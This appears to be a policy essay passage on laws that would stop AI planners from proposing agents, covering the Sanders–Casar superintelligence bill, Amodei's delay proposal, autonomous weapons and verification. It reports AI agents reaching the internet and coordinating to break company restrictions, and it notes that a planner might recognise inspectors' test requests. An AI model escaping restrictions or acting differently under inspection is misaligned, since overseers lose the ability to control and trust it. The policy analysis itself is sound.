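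Less than a week after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, it was too early to tell whether rivals would follow. OpenAI had already stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI would lose much less business under shared limits than by matching Anthropic's delay on its own. Amodei also wants rivals to face the same limits, and he proposed legislation in the essay that announced the delay.

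## Whether governments would impose the rule and keep it

If a law bound every AI company, those that follow the rule would not lose customers to rivals with less restricted planners. No government appears to have passed such a law. The closest laws and bills restrict what automation may decide or how capable an AI system may be, but they still allow most planners to propose agents and scripts.

### Laws already in force

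The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, limits some automation directly. It gives people the right, with exceptions such as explicit consent, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right might stop the clinic's booking agent from striking patients off the register for missing appointments. But the right would apply equally whether an AI planner or a programmer had thought of the agent, and it would not stop the agent from phoning patients.

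The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans certain uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and places extra duties on the developers of models trained with the most computing power. It does not forbid those models to recommend building other AI systems. The US Congress had done little to restrain the AI industry by September 2026, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

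Governments have also agreed on an approach that makes a rule for all planners less likely. Forkast reports that at the start of September, all 20 members of the G20 endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new regulators just for AI and favour applying each sector's existing rules instead. A health regulator could then decide whether clinics may use booking agents, but nobody would be responsible for a planner that proposes agents in every industry.

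### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the strictest American proposal on September 23. The bill would ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

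Developers would also have to stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Sanders's office cites as one reason for acting a July 2026 breach in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions.

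The part most relevant to planners is a separate ban on "superintelligence precursor" traits. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe these traits:

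- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- hacking into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also counts subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous capability.

None of these traits is specifically the ability to create agents. The closest is the ability to automate AI research, which includes designing new AI systems. A planner with that ability would be illegal under the bill even if it only proposed tasks for people. A weaker planner could legally recommend a booking agent to every clinic in the country, since connecting an existing model to an appointment book is hardly AI research.

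A company can obey the agent ban by removing forbidden plans and selling the rest. It could obey the trait ban only by giving up the model or removing the ability, and it would usually lose far more business that way.

### Narrower proposals

In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might win some Republican support. A day before he first posted the idea, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development, Reason reports.

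Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a delay instead of a ban. The law he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

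If the new model made researchers 20% more productive, a company that waited that long would lose 12 to 18 days of ordinary work. If the model doubled their productivity, the company would lose 60 to 90 days. Companies under the same law would all lose time, so most of the competitive disadvantage would be against foreign rivals.

The proposals would treat the same plan very differently:

| What the plan contains | Agent ban | Sanders and Casar's bill | Casar's narrow ban | Amodei's wait |
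|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nightly reminder script | Allowed | Allowed, unless the planner has a banned trait | Allowed | Allowed |
| A booking agent for a clinic | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the planner has a banned trait | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agents that design a better AI model | Forbidden | Planner probably illegal | Probably forbidden | Allowed after the wait, if the planner is a much stronger model |

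A rule limited to the last row would leave nearly all customers unaffected. It would also do nothing about the danger Armstrong described, in which a user approves a plan for an ordinary goal and gets an agent.

Two other American bills deal with agents more directly, but neither would forbid anything. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for deploying agents safely, according to the news site Common Dreams. The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act would fund research on how to detect and prevent self-replication and self-set goals in AI systems, according to Rep. Sherman's office. A planner that recommends running a copy of itself comes close to self-replication. If detecting self-replication still requires research, a legal ban on it would be hard to enforce today.

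### Objections and replies

Reason mainly objects that the Sanders and Casar bill would make existing AI illegal because of what future AI might do. It cites the sponsors' press release, which says current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both abilities the bill would ban. The bill also doesn't define recursive self-improvement, and its criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

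Casar replied to the general worry by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, which applies only above the training threshold. But the ban on traits is separate from the pause, so his reply does not address Reason's objection.

The number of current models the bill would outlaw depends partly on what "automate" means. If automating research means doing it without people, models that still need a person to steer them might not have the first trait. If it means doing a large share of the work, many of those models would have it. Sanders and Casar might accept the wider reading, since they believe companies are already losing control of their most advanced systems.

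The sponsors tightened one definition. Under their September 3 summary, a system was superintelligent if it matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. Under the bill they introduced, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to qualify. An agent ban would need similarly careful wording, because a ban on any plan that "could lead to" an agent would cover advice to hire a programmer.

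Amodei's proposal met the opposite objection, that it would suit the companies it regulates. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called it "regulatory capture". Outside testing and resident evaluators do burden small companies more. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on them, and one with $100 million would spend 20%. But the wait would mostly affect companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, because only they have much stronger models to delay. A law could also exempt companies below a certain size.

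Sanders is also suspicious of large AI companies, but his suspicion leads him to want stricter rules. "We cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules," he said when he introduced the bill. Casar argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. On September 3, the sponsors complained that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken no meaningful steps to honour their promises to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused or delayed some training. That weakens the complaint, but the companies are still free to decide when to resume.

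An agent ban would be harder to defend against the charge of regulatory capture. Large customers with their own programmers would lose least under it, so the ban would favour them even if no AI company had asked for it.

### Whether such a law could pass

Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders introduced his bill, and ABC News considered it unlikely to pass. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders expects to try again in January, after the November midterms, with a Senate majority behind him. But Trump has resisted greater oversight of AI and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

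*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Sanders acknowledged in a Senate speech in December that the fears might prove misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Some employees of AI companies support his bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

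That support does not readily extend to a rule about plans, because hardly anyone sees what a planner proposes to a clinic. People can see data centres from the road, and many do not want them nearby. In the midterms, voters helped pass 46 of 47 measures restricting them. Popular pressure is therefore more likely to produce limits on data centres or the largest models.

An agent ban would have many more opponents than a ban on superintelligence, which nobody yet sells. Clinics, banks and software companies already use agents, and each could ask for an exemption. Legislators could keep the law but grant so many exemptions that it restrained few planners.

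### The United States and China

National rivalry gives governments another reason to refuse the rule. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep America's lead over China. A government that believes this will accept large risks to stay ahead. Casar reported that people in the technology industry and elsewhere objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

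The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. Representative Casar compared this to Cold War agreements in an interview posted as Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for a more modest agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

By the end of 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk but had published few specific limits. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump met Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported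 in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement issued after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). With only a spoken assurance, each side can decide later what it promised. Even a written promise of "human control" might not require the rule, because a person who reads a plan and approves the agent in it has arguably exercised control.

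There are also security arguments against racing. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a British bill with the same aim as Sanders's. Its sponsor argued that superintelligent AI developed in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If a country's own AI is the main danger to it, a ban makes the country safer even when rivals refuse to join. This is a reasonable case for not building a system that nobody can control. It is a much weaker case for the agent ban, because a clinic's booking agent does not threaten the state and a foreign rival gains from every useful agent the country gives up.

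### Limits on governments' own agents and weapons

Governments can restrict agents more easily in their own offices, where they own the computers. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers because of security risks. Around the same time, some Chinese local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built products with OpenClaw. The warnings concerned data secrecy and applied to only one product, so offices could still use other agents.

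States have been choosing between human control and advantage for longer with autonomous weapons. The comparison is imperfect because the debate over weapons is about what a machine may do rather than what it may suggest. But the advantage of acting without a person is much easier to see in war than in office work.

Navies stopped requiring human approval for each shot decades ago for the most urgent threats. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. Approving each shot would often take too long, so the crew supervises the gun and can switch it off.

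Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, required weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a person to approve every target. Senior officials had to review many new autonomous weapons, but the directive exempted supervised defences like Phalanx and let the department waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when the pressure to abandon it was greatest.

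Automation also caused deaths in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one during the invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. The batteries' software had misidentified the aircraft as threats, and operators had little time to check the identification. The United States kept using Patriot because it still needed a defence against missiles.

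In Ukraine, jamming gave both armies a strong reason to reduce human control. A pilot steers an attack drone by radio, and a jammer can cut the link just before the drone hits. Developers responded with software that follows a target the pilot has chosen and steers the last part of the flight. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. A person still picks the target, but can't always call off the attack at the last moment anymore.

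Since 2018, China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Its definition covers only weapons that kill indiscriminately and that nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so countries would give up little by accepting the ban. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, by contrast, a single trait is enough to make a system illegal. States will find it easier to agree on a definition like China's, but an agent ban written that way would allow almost every agent that companies want to sell.

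Nuclear weapons are the main case in which states have promised to keep people in charge. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting. Submarines that can survive a first strike give these governments time to decide, so they gain little from automating the decision, while a mistake could kill millions.

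A government will keep a limit only if the advantage it gives up is smaller than the harm it avoids plus any penalty for breaking the limit. The difference between drones and nuclear weapons fits this condition. Most uses of a planner are like neither: a clinic would lose 20 hours a week under an agent ban, and its agent is unlikely to cause a disaster. Governments would therefore be more likely to keep the ban for a few dangerous uses, such as planning for nuclear forces or power grids, than for planners in general.

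### Why the rule is hard to check

Governments can agree on a limit more easily if each can see whether the other obeys it. Large training runs are relatively easy to detect. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Reaching the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations takes

10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds

To finish the run in 90 days, a company would need about 3,200 such chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts including its cooling, the run would draw about 4.5 megawatts. Inspectors could look for the chip purchases, the power use and the building. A company might try to hide the run by splitting it between sites or buying smuggled chips. Faster chips will also reduce the number it needs, but the equipment would still be hard to conceal.

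The clinic's reminder script might be 30 lines long. It runs on any office computer, fits in an email and looks like millions of other harmless programs. An agent can be almost as small, because it may be just a page of instructions and a connection to a model that another company runs. That company could notice heavy use, but it could not see the agent if the clinic ran a freely downloadable model on its own machine instead.

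| | Large training run | Lasting script or agent | Plan that proposes an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Thousands of chips for months | A few pages of text and an ordinary computer | A few sentences |
| Where inspectors would look | Chip sales, power use, data centres | Private computers | Private conversations |
| What finding it proves | Somebody trained a large model | Somebody automated a task | A planner broke the rule |

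Even if an inspector searched all of the clinic's computers and found a booking agent, that would not prove a violation, because the rule forbids the planner from suggesting agents but lets people build them themselves. The inspector would still have to show that the idea came from the planner and not from the manager, and the only proof might be a conversation that the clinic has deleted. Reading everyone's conversations would expose patients' records and business secrets, so few governments would allow foreign inspectors to do it.

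Regulators could instead test planners that companies sell to the public. An inspector would pose as a customer, send many ordinary requests and check whether the plans include building agents. If a planner breaks the ban once in 1,000 answers, the inspector has a 63% chance of catching at least one violation with 1,000 requests, and a 95% chance with 3,000. Inspectors would almost immediately catch a company that openly sold agent-building plans. The test works less well if the planner can recognise an inspector's requests, or if the company offers a different version to trusted customers.

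The evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies could cover part of this gap. They could examine the planner's instructions and the filter that checks its plans, and compare the version under test with the one customers use. A country could require this of companies within its borders, but it could not easily arrange such checks on a planner that a rival's army or laboratory uses in secret, because that planner has no customers and may run on computers the rival keeps for other work.
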